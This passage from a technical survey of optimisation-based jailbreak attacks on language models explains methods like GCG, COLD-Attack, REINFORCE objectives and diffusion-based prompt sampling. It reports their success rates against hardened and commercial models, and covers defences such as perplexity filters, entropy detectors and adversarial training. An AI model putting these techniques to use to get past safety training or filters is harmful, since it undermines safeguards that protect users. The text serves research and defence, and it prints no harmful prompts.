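The filter stopped nearly all GCG and PRS prompts that the researchers had not adapted to it. After adaptation, both attacks still beat the methods designed to write fluent text, though GCG's lead over AutoDAN-Liu was small. A token search that produced high-perplexity prompts in its original paper may therefore still work under a perplexity limit if it is adapted to that limit.

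However, the limit is lenient, and a count of neighbouring pairs cannot detect a passage that wanders from subject to subject. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit to let through only 95% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 62% on the same 50 requests at the lenient setting. The comparison also includes no relaxed method, so it does not show how COLD-Attack would rank. COLD-Attack's prompts should pass such a filter easily, because language models already give them low perplexity.

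PRS's ranking depends heavily on the task. *Claudini* tested PRS without its template and specially chosen starting suffixes, and PRS's average loss was 12.33, worse than a uniform guess. With them, PRS is by far the strongest attack in the jailbreak comparison. Much of its strength probably comes from the template, which a benchmark for optimisers is meant to exclude.

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity and compared it with the version for their pair-counting filter. Both attacks reached 62%, but the one on the model-based filter needed about 4.5 times as many operations. A researcher with limited compute might have stopped early and wrongly concluded that the model-based filter was safer.

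HarmBench's judge matched hand labels on 92% of 2,000 replies. It counted 4% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 18% of the successful ones, so the success rates in the table are more likely to be too low than too high where attacks often work.

### Rewarding the whole reply

Geisler and colleagues (2025) describe a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly, with text that read almost as mockery of the attacker. Boreiko and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Gemma 7B, which often refused immediately after producing the target opening, but only when the safety system prompt was present.

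Geisler and colleagues therefore replaced the target loss with the expected score of the model's own replies:

V(x) = Σ p(y | x) R(y).

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible reply, and R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, V is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply. The sum covers too many replies to compute, but sampling a few gives an estimate.

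The search also needs a gradient, and neither the sampled text nor the judge's verdict provides one. REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, avoids the problem with the identity

∇V = average of R(y) ∇log p(y | x),

where the average is over replies drawn from the model. The only gradient on the right is that of the reply's log-probability, which the model can supply. The judge only has to return a number.

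Geisler and colleagues subtract the average score of the other replies from each reply's score to make the estimate less noisy. Suppose we sample three replies while searching for a prompt that gets the leek soup recipe from the cooking assistant.

| Reply | Score | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe | 0.9 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| A joke about soup | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| A refusal | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |

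The search then changes the prompt to make the recipe more likely and the other two replies less likely. The recipe doesn't have to begin with "Sure", because the attacker no longer chooses the wording.

This works only once some replies succeed, because nearly all of them are refusals at the start, and refusals give the search little direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add replies that they did not draw at random, including the old fixed opening, the model's single most likely reply and, once there is one, a successful reply from earlier in the search. These additions bias the estimate, but they turned out to be essential. On Llama 3 8B, GCG with the fixed opening succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding one random reply gave 36%. Including a successful reply raised the figure to 56%, and including the most likely reply raised it to 73%.

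The next table adds REINFORCE to the earlier comparison of GCG and PGD on 200 HarmBench requests, again with HarmBench's judge deciding success.

| Model | GCG: fixed opening → REINFORCE | PGD: fixed opening → REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 86% → 95% | 87% → 94% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% → 88% | 56% → 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% → 87% | 54% → 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% → 73% | 57% → 69% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% → 56% | 17% → 22% |

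For GCG, the same judge guided the search and scored its success, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. A different HarmBench judge, based on Mistral 7B, guided PGD's search, and PGD still improved on every model, by 5 to 30 points. The two judges may share some errors, but exploiting the mistakes of only one judge does not explain the whole gain.

On the Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers, REINFORCE succeeded on 23% of requests, compared with 2% for the ordinary target loss. The 50% rate comes from a further test in which Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with a harmful reply they had already obtained from the unprotected model. They counted only requests for which they had such a reply. They add that the protected model's replies often break down into stuttering towards the end.

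GCG uses its objective first to shortlist replacement tokens and then to choose among them, and another experiment tested these two uses separately. Shortlisting tokens at random and choosing among them with the new objective worked much better than ordinary GCG. Shortlisting with the old gradient and choosing with the new objective also worked well. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the new objective to choose tokens, and better gradients mattered less.

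In *Claudini*, by contrast, the REINFORCE version of GCG ranked near the bottom, with an average loss of about 16. Instead of using a judge, *Claudini* scored the model's replies by the share of target tokens they matched. The targets were ten random tokens, which hardly ever appear by chance, so almost every reply would have scored zero and given the search little to learn from.

### COLD-Attack in its rivals' jailbreak tests

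Two papers that introduce competing attacks have tested COLD-Attack on newer models. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety classifier to find a harmful reply, then searches for a prompt that produces it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly samples replies from the model under attack and adopts the most promising one as the next target. Both teams used 100 AdvBench requests. The table gives averages over the models each team tested and, for *NonTextual Target Attack*, over two judges as well.

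| Test | GCG | COLD-Attack | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues, 300 steps | 25.5% | 47.0% | 98.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, 100 steps | 26.0% | 48.5% | 96.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, default settings for older methods | 40.8% | 54.2% | 96.8% |

COLD-Attack beat GCG in all three comparisons, although it had done far worse at forcing random tokens. It was also much faster. For the same number of steps on Llama 3, GCG took 16.1 hours and COLD-Attack took 1.7 in one paper, while GCG took 42.8 hours and COLD-Attack took 2.7 in the other. Running COLD-Attack for 2,000 steps instead of 100 raised its average by only about six points, which suggests that the number of steps was not its main limitation.

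The averages again hide large differences between models. Xiu and colleagues found that COLD-Attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Mistral but 13% of requests to Qwen 2.5. I-GCG, the refinement of GCG, reached 89% on Vicuna but only 15% on Llama 3.

By default, Xiu and colleagues' method uses COLD-Attack's style of optimisation with a changing target. Its high score suggests that aiming for a fixed opening limits COLD-Attack. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the changing target, because the method also adjusts the length of the suffix and checks for success after every round, which gives it many attempts. The scorer that picks its targets also rates the same five qualities as the scorer that decides success, which favours it over the older methods.

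Whether GCG or COLD-Attack ranks higher can depend on the judge. Huang and colleagues had three commercial models judge replies from Llama 3.

| Judge | GCG | COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 32% |

COLD-Attack was 24 points ahead with GPT-4o as the judge and 10 points behind with Gemini. With Claude, the gap was 5 points, which is well within the margin of error for 100 requests.

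### Do the prompts work on closed models?

Gradient methods can attack closed commercial models only with prompts optimised on open ones, as Zou and colleagues did when they tested GCG. Guo and colleagues tried this with 50 requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 2% of the requests and GPT-4 with 6%.

| Source model | COLD-Attack on GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN-Zhu on GPT-3.5 | GCG on GPT-3.5 | COLD-Attack on GPT-4 | AutoDAN-Zhu on GPT-4 |
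|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | 26% | 18% | 10% | 34% | 30% |
| Mistral | 32% | 26% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Llama 2 | 30% | 12% | 10% | 32% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 16% | 34% | 16% | 36% | 34% |

COLD-Attack's prompts succeeded on 66% to 90% of requests to the models they were made for, but most of that success did not transfer. On GPT-3.5, its prompts transferred better than GCG's from three of the four source models. On GPT-4, the gaps between COLD-Attack and AutoDAN-Zhu are too small to mean much with 50 requests. AutoDAN-Liu, which starts from human-written jailbreaks, did better than both on GPT-3.5, at 40% to 60%, and about as well as COLD-Attack on GPT-4, at 34% to 46%.

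Later results are mixed. Xu and colleagues optimised a single suffix with TAO-Attack on Vicuna-7B, and it succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low, though higher than those of the older methods. Boreiko and colleagues report consistently high transfer to most of the larger models they tried, including GPT models, even for prompts made under stricter fluency limits. Those prompts came from an attack with a handwritten template, which may account for much of the transfer.

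Newer evidence on COLD-Attack is discouraging. Huang and colleagues tested its prompts on three larger models with two judges. The attack succeeded on 20% to 26% of requests for Llama 3 70B, 4% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, and 2% to 5% for Grok-3, the only one of the three whose weights are not public. Huang and colleagues' own method reached 20% to 35%. They allowed only 100 optimisation steps and one query per prompt, so a longer search might transfer better. Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so the figures don't indicate how well the attacks would work on commercial models of late 2026.

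In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why transfer is so uneven. For each of four open models, they made 10,000 GCG suffixes (100 for each of 100 requests) and tested them on requests the suffixes had not been optimised for. Their explanation uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

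For each request and suffix, they measured how far the suffix moved the activations away from refusal and how far it moved them sideways. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix changes a request's activations from (3, 1) to (1, 2). The suffix has moved the activations 2 units away from refusal and 1 unit sideways.

Suffixes that pushed strongly away from the refusal direction transferred best. Shifts perpendicular to that direction mattered less, and their effect depended on the model. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak with any suffix. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix worked on both. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

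Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. By the same pattern, suffixes would transfer less well from an open model to a commercial model with stronger safety training than in the other direction, although Ball and colleagues tested only open models.

A suffix can lose much of its effect when a developer makes a fairly small change to a model. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes transferred much less well between a model and a version of it adapted with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional weights.

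## Can the search be replaced by decoding or sampling from a model?

The methods so far choose particular tokens, either by testing replacements or by rounding mixtures. Two newer approaches leave the wording to a language model. One optimises a vector and has the model turn it into text. The other samples prompts from a model that has learned how prompts and replies occur together, without optimising for each request.

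### Putting a vector into words

*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) begins with free vectors, as regularised relaxation does. It places a block of vectors after the request and uses gradient descent to lower the target loss. It then feeds the block back to the same model as if it were a message and has the model summarise it, rather than rounding each vector to the nearest token. The summary becomes the suffix. If the suffix fails, its embeddings are the starting point for another round.

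The summary is fluent because a language model generated it in the usual way. However, its effect may differ from the vector's, since the model only has to produce a plausible summary.

The table gives results for 200 AdvBench requests. A reply counted as a success if it had no refusal phrase and contained keywords from the request.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN-Liu | LARGO | Perplexity of LARGO's suffixes |
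|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | 18% | 42% | 65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 7% | 51% | 26 |
| Phi-3 4B | 54.5% | 76% | 79% | 54 |

LARGO is clearly ahead of both other methods only on Llama 2 13B. On each of the other models, it succeeded on only six more requests than the better of the two. When GPT-4 applied the stricter StrongREJECT criteria to the replies from Llama 2 7B, it put LARGO's success rate at 28% and GCG's at 25.5%. LARGO's lead over GCG was larger on JailbreakBench, another set of test requests. But the paper describes a sample of 200 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100, so the results on that benchmark are hard to interpret.

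The gain in fluency is much clearer, since GCG's suffixes had perplexities of 3,250 to 4,616. LARGO's suffixes are mostly ordinary prose about something unrelated to the request. A harmless equivalent would be a request for a leek soup recipe followed by a paragraph about a late parcel. Several of the printed replies blend the two subjects. Such a reply can contain the right keywords without being useful, which may be one reason the stricter judge gave lower scores.

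Li, Wang and Mao also optimised one suffix on ten requests and tried it on 200 others. It succeeded on 20% to 22% of them, depending on the model, while GCG's suffix succeeded on 5.5% to 9.5%.

### How much of the vector's effect survives?

The paper does not report how often the vectors work before translation, so nobody can directly calculate how much translation lowers the success rate. On Llama 2 7B, 58% of requests never led to a working suffix. Successful attacks took 6.4 rounds on average, so the first translation usually failed. The vector itself may have caused some of these failures, because a low target loss does not guarantee a harmful reply.

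To test whether the vector's content matters, Li, Wang and Mao had the models translate random vectors, which also produced readable paragraphs. These paragraphs succeeded on only 2% to 5.5% of requests, compared with 42% to 79% for those from optimised vectors, so an arbitrary distracting paragraph is not enough.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. The optimised attack had up to 15 rounds to find a working suffix, and the paper doesn't say whether the random vectors had as many. If the random vectors had only one attempt each, giving them 15 independent attempts at the same success rates would have produced success on about 26% of requests for Llama 2 7B, 32% for Llama 2 13B and 57% for Phi-3. In that case, repetition could explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

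### Sampling a prompt to fit a reply

A chat model that writes from left to right gives the probability of a reply y after a prompt x. An attacker wants the reverse, the probability of each prompt given the reply. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y).

Suppose ordinary text contains only three prompts, and the reply is a recipe for leek soup.

| Prompt | How common it is | Chance that the recipe follows | Product | Probability given the recipe |
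|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make leek soup? | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| What should I cook tonight? | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| What is a leek? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The negative logarithm of the product p(x) p(y | x) is −log p(x) − log p(y | x), a fluency score plus a target loss. This distribution therefore has the same form as the one COLD-Attack's energy defines, but its target loss comes from a model of ordinary text instead of the model under attack.

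A diffusion language model can sample from this distribution without a search. It is trained to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can fill in a beginning that suits a given ending. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) fix the reply and have such a model fill in the prompt. They generate the prompts without using the attacked model, so they can try the same prompts on any number of models.

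### How many samples does it take?

If one sampled prompt succeeds with probability a, and the samples are independent, then at least one of N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ.

If each sample succeeds independently with probability a = 0.05, the chance that at least one of N = 50 samples succeeds is 92%. A sampler that usually fails can therefore still be a strong attack if sampling takes little compute.

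The formula holds for a single request. Across many requests, a can vary, which lowers the overall success rate. If a is 0.1 for half the requests and 0 for the rest, the average is still 0.05, but 50 samples succeed on only about 50% of requests.

Rajput and Subramanyam's *SALSA* (2026) provides data to test this. They trained a small generator on suffixes that GCG had found, then sampled new ones and tried them on Llama 2 13B. A language model judged the replies to 100 AdvBench requests. The last column applies the formula with a = 0.05, the success rate they measured for one sample.

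| Samples per request | Measured ASR | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The formula fits well up to 25 samples but overestimates success beyond that, which would happen if some requests were harder than others. The starting success rate is also uncertain, because 5 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

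### The two fidelity assumptions

Lüdke and colleagues give two assumptions under which a should be large enough to be useful. Let q be the distribution of ordinary text. Surrogate fidelity means that the sampler's prompts for a given reply are distributed nearly as in q. Target fidelity means that the attacked model's replies to any prompt are distributed nearly as in q. If the total variation distances are at most ε₁ and ε₂, then

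a ≥ q(prompts scoring at least τ + ε₂ | y) − ε₁.

A prompt's score is the average harmfulness of the replies to it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a prompt succeeds if it scores at least τ. If 12% of the prompts that precede the reply in ordinary text score at least τ + ε₂, and ε₁ is 0.07, then a is at least 0.05.

Safety training breaks the second assumption. Suppose people asked for a leek soup recipe give one 90% of the time, but a cooking assistant trained to withhold it gives one only 1% of the time. Then ε₂ is at least 0.89. With τ = 0.5, a prompt would need a score of at least 1.39, which is impossible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

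Lüdke and colleagues acknowledge that safety training deliberately makes models depart from ordinary text, but argue that the proof needs its assumptions to hold only for successful prompts, and that q can be any suitable reference distribution, even the attacked model's own. If q is the model's own distribution, target fidelity holds automatically, but the theory no longer explains why the sampler should often find successful prompts, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

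A test of surrogate fidelity compared three diffusion models trained on different amounts of text. The targets were three versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attacks using latent adversarial training (LAT), circuit breakers and MixAT, which trains on both continuous and discrete attacks. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored the replies.

| Sampler's training data | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
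|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 trillion tokens | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| 2.3 trillion tokens | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| 20 trillion tokens | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The trend agrees with the theory, but most of it comes from the model in the first row, which had also learned to write from left to right before its diffusion training. Lüdke and colleagues think this made it worse at inferring prompts from replies. Of the other two models, the one trained on nearly nine times as much data scored only 2 to 8 points higher. Lüdke and colleagues also found that diffusion models tuned to follow instructions were poor samplers, apparently because the tuning taught them to predict replies from prompts and weakened their ability to infer prompts from replies.

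In another test, replies to the prompts became steadily more harmful as the diffusion model filled the prompts in. Lüdke and colleagues take this as evidence that the sampler and the target are close. However, they averaged only over attacks that eventually succeeded, so some rise in harmfulness was bound to appear.

The test of target fidelity is weaker. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse sampled prompts, and sampling then succeeded much less often. The theory predicts this, but almost any theory would predict that training on an attack's own output weakens the attack.

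### The comparison on hardened models

Lüdke and colleagues compared sampling with other attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, again with StrongREJECT as the judge. One of those attacks, Best-of-N, randomly changes characters in the request. The paraphrases came from a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
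| GCG | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PGD | 13% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 59% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases | – | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Sampled prompts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

GCG and PGD optimised their text against each model separately and still mostly failed on the hardened versions. The sampled prompts, which were generated without any access to those models, succeeded on at least 88% of requests. A model that resists optimised text can evidently still be vulnerable to a wide range of natural prompts.

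However, the number of attempts makes the percentages hard to compare. Sampling had 2,000 attempts per request, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. If every request were equally hard, a success probability of about 0.1% per sample would be enough to reach 88%. The fairest comparisons are with Best-of-N and the paraphrases, which also had 2,000 attempts, and sampling beat both on every hardened model.

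As with COLD-Attack's eight prompts, repeated attempts give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. Over 2,000 attempts, even one such error per thousand harmless replies could make a failed attack count as a success. Best-of-N's 2% success rate on MixAT shows that StrongREJECT did not make errors that often on every kind of reply, but sampled prompts may produce more borderline replies. With HarmBench's judge, sampling's success rate fell from 98% to 82% on LAT, from 100% to 91% on circuit breakers and from 88% to 45% on MixAT. Sampling still beat Best-of-N on all three, so its lead is better established than its exact success rate.

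*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* tested published prompts from the sampling method with a single final prompt per request, which GPT-4o picked as the most harmful of the 32 with the lowest target loss. By HarmBench's judge, these prompts succeeded on 23% of 48 requests to Llama 3 8B, far below the 100% in the table. The number of attempts is probably not the only reason for the gap, because this test used a compressed version of the model. Compression can make a large difference, as GCG scored 0% on the compressed model and 25% on the original.

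Lüdke and colleagues also tried 100 sampled prompts per request on GPT-5, a commercial model from August 2025, with its reasoning set to the minimum. Sampling succeeded on 53% of requests, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG suffixes optimized on Llama 3. They describe sampling as using orders of magnitude less compute than the other methods, but their estimate covers only generating the prompts. Someone testing a model also has to generate and judge a reply to each one.

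### What happens to control?

COLD-Attack can add an energy term for any differentiable requirement, although the terms compete. A plain sampler instead produces prompts that are likely, given its training data, to come before the chosen reply. In Lüdke and colleagues' experiments, the prompts had perplexity close to that of ordinary user prompts without a separate fluency term. But a prompt that fits the reply may not make the original request. For example, if the original request was for a leek soup recipe, the reply "Here is a recipe for leek soup" could also follow a question about what to do with leftover leeks.

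A researcher could enforce a requirement by discarding samples that don't meet it, but this can greatly increase the number of samples needed. Suppose 5% of sampled prompts succeed, and 1% of those contain the word "winter". About 50 samples give a 92% chance of finding a successful prompt, but requiring the prompt to contain "winter" raises that number to about 5,000.

In principle, a diffusion model suits placement because it can fill a gap between two fixed passages, taking both into account. But when Lüdke and colleagues fixed the beginning of the prompt, the attack became less successful. They also tried steering the sampler towards prompts that made the target reply more likely under the attacked model. With the same amount of computation, this worked no better than drawing more samples without steering.

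Other researchers have combined sampling with guidance more successfully, though there is little published work. In their June 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed found only four papers that use diffusion models to attack text models.

*DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a diffusion model trained to paraphrase. As the model removes noise from a draft, gradients adjust the draft to keep its average token embedding close to the original request's, as in COLD-Attack. They also push the attacked model's internal activations to resemble those for harmless prompts, which requires white-box access. On Llama 3, with GPT-4o as the judge, the method succeeded on 74% of requests, compared with 49% for COLD-Attack and 54% for GCG. It took about as long as COLD-Attack.

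In an ablation in the same paper, Wang and colleagues optimised free vectors directly, without the diffusion model. Perplexity on Llama 3 rose from 35 to 299, and the success rate fell to 60%. The gradients could still find working prompts, but most of the fluency had come from the diffusion model.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, like GCG, measures the loss before adopting a token, but it uses a diffusion model to propose the candidates. It succeeded on 85% of 48 requests to the compressed Llama 3 8B, according to HarmBench's judge. The method still needs a perplexity penalty to keep the text fluent; without one, average perplexity rose from 78 to 949. Repeatedly selecting for low target loss evidently pulls the text away from ordinary language, even when each candidate is plausible.

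A sampler can also learn from its own results. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) score a diffusion model's prompts, train the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones, and repeat. This reintroduces optimisation, but of the sampler's weights instead of one prompt's tokens, so later requests can benefit too.

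A sampler depends closely on its training examples, as SALSA's generator shows. It was trained on 1,686 GCG suffixes, about three-quarters of them optimized on one model. Rajput and Subramanyam note that it can represent only patterns found in those suffixes, and they expect to have to collect new ones and retrain it as developers change their safety training.

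## What have defenders learned from these attacks?

Developers can try to block an adversarial prompt before the model reads it, or train the model to refuse it. The earliest defences against GCG were filters that flagged prompts with strange wording.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a limit. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* set the limit at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so every harmful request passed in its plain form and the filter reacted only to unusual wording. The filter stopped at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five open models, because GCG's suffixes are mostly jumbled fragments.

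A filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt can miss a short garbled suffix after a long ordinary passage. Suppose 90 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and a ten-token suffix has a perplexity of 2,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is 20^0.9 × 2,000^0.1, or about 32. The researchers therefore also tested a windowed filter, which checks each stretch of ten tokens separately. The window containing the suffix has a perplexity of 2,000.

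Both filters also block some ordinary prompts. The table shows how many instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, each filter wrongly blocked. The number depends on which model computes the perplexity.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11% | 15% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 16% |
| MPT | 8% | 7% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 2% |
| Falcon | 3% | 4% |
| Average | 6% | 9% |

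The researchers consider it untenable to reject nearly one in ten ordinary requests. They suggest passing suspicious prompts to a second defence instead, such as having another model rewrite them. Rewriting tends to destroy the exact tokens that a GCG suffix depends on, but it can also make the answers worse, so it is better to rewrite only flagged prompts than all traffic.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked more closely at the false alarms in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These ordinary prompts were often single words or short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

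GCG prompts are longer because they consist of a full request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and the published scores imply about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms, because the ordinary test prompts came from the same collections as the training data.

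The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text. Search methods that produce fluent prompts can evade perplexity filters too. A perplexity filter did not reduce AutoDAN-Zhu's success, and most of COLD-Attack's prompts passed when Guo and colleagues set the limit at 60. That limit is strict, since some plain AdvBench requests have a perplexity above 100.

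### COLD-Attack against other defences

Guo and colleagues also tested defences that do not depend on perplexity. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the replies. RAIN has the model assess its own reply as it writes and backtrack if the text looks harmful. The table gives COLD-Attack's success rate on 50 requests, measured by phrase matching.

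| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| SmoothLLM | 76% | 60% | 56% | 66% |
| RAIN | 94% | 88% | 80% | 56% |

SmoothLLM works well against GCG because changing a character can break up the tokens GCG chose. A sentence with a few typing errors usually keeps its meaning, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this is why SmoothLLM was less effective against COLD-Attack. Checking the replies with a separate safety classifier worked best, reducing the success rate to between 32% and 42%.

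These rates probably overstate harmful compliance, because phrase matching can count a confused answer to a scrambled prompt as a success. But Guo and colleagues did not adapt COLD-Attack to any of these defences, and an adapted version might have succeeded more often.

### Looking for a change partway through the prompt

A fluent suffix may still change how predictable the text is. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for this change in the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. For example, entropy is low after "once upon a" and higher after "I would like to buy a".

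One detector first measures the entropy at each token of the system prompt, which is the same for all users, and finds the median and the typical deviation from it. It then scores each token in the user's message by how many typical deviations its entropy is above or below that median. If the median is 2 and the typical deviation is 0.5, an entropy of 3 gets a score of +2.

The detector then keeps a running total of these scores, which it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative:

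W ← max(0, W + Z),

where Z is the current token's score. For scores of 0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, the total goes through 0.5, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.5. With a limit of 3, the alarm goes off at the sixth token. The last reset was at the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the third. A single surprising word raises the total only briefly, whereas a long stretch of raised entropy keeps adding to it. This procedure, known as CUSUM, dates from 1954.

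Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts for each of six open models. The attacks came from GCG, BEAST, AutoDAN-Zhu, AutoDAN-Liu and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write suffixes. The researchers chose ordinary prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, so that a plain perplexity filter could do no better than chance.

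They report two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, with recall, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In this test, flagging every prompt would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The table compares the detector with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model.

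| Model | F1: perplexity | F1: entropy | AUROC: perplexity | AUROC: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The improvement is clear on three models and small or absent on the others, and it seems to come more from the running total than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues computed a running total of each token's negative log-probability on Llama 2 7B, F1 rose to 0.87. They still kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

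An F1 of 0.82 still allows many false alarms. On Llama 2 7B, about 80% of the prompts the detector flagged were attacks, which together with the F1 score implies that it caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts. At these rates, if 100 of every 10,000 prompts were attacks, the detector would correctly flag about 85 prompts and wrongly flag about 2,200. Everyday traffic should be easier than this deliberately difficult test set, but the detector would still work better as a first check than as a reason to block someone. In a separate test with mostly ordinary traffic, using the detector to decide which prompts to send to a safety classifier cut the classifier's work by 42% with little effect on F1.

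The detector's advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the limit without using one type of attack and tested on that type, the detector's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. Both ranges are low partly because each test had far more ordinary prompts than attacks. The detector scored slightly higher than windowed perplexity at a more sensitive setting outside the standard CUSUM procedure.

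None of the five types of attack searches over logits, so the results do not show how well the detector would work against COLD-Attack. The test also covered only text added after a request. COLD-Attack's paraphrases replace the whole request, so there is no ordinary opening to compare with a suffix, although the detector could still detect a difference between the paraphrase and the system prompt.

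### Training against perturbed embeddings

Unlike filters, adversarial training changes the model itself, teaching it to refuse attacks. HarmBench introduced R2D2, which does this with GCG suffixes. Each attack took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, even with shortcuts to reduce computation.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024) avoided the search for tokens. Attacks used in training don't have to be text that someone could type, so they add a small vector δ to each token's embedding and use gradient descent to make a harmful reply more likely. They limit the length of δ to a small fraction of a typical embedding's length. Each attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, and the researchers estimate the whole training run needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

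Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then updates the model's weights to lower

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good reply | ordinary request),

where x + δ is the perturbed request. The first two terms make the model refuse, and the third preserves its ordinary behaviour. Without the third term, a model could do well by refusing everything. The researchers also stop rewarding progress on the first two terms beyond a certain point. A variant called CAPO replaces the third term with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

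Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with GCG, AutoDAN-Liu and the rewriting attack PAIR, using 40 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's judge. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 trained with CAPO resisted every attack, although zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. CAT was less consistent, and PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT-trained versions of Phi-3 and Mistral.

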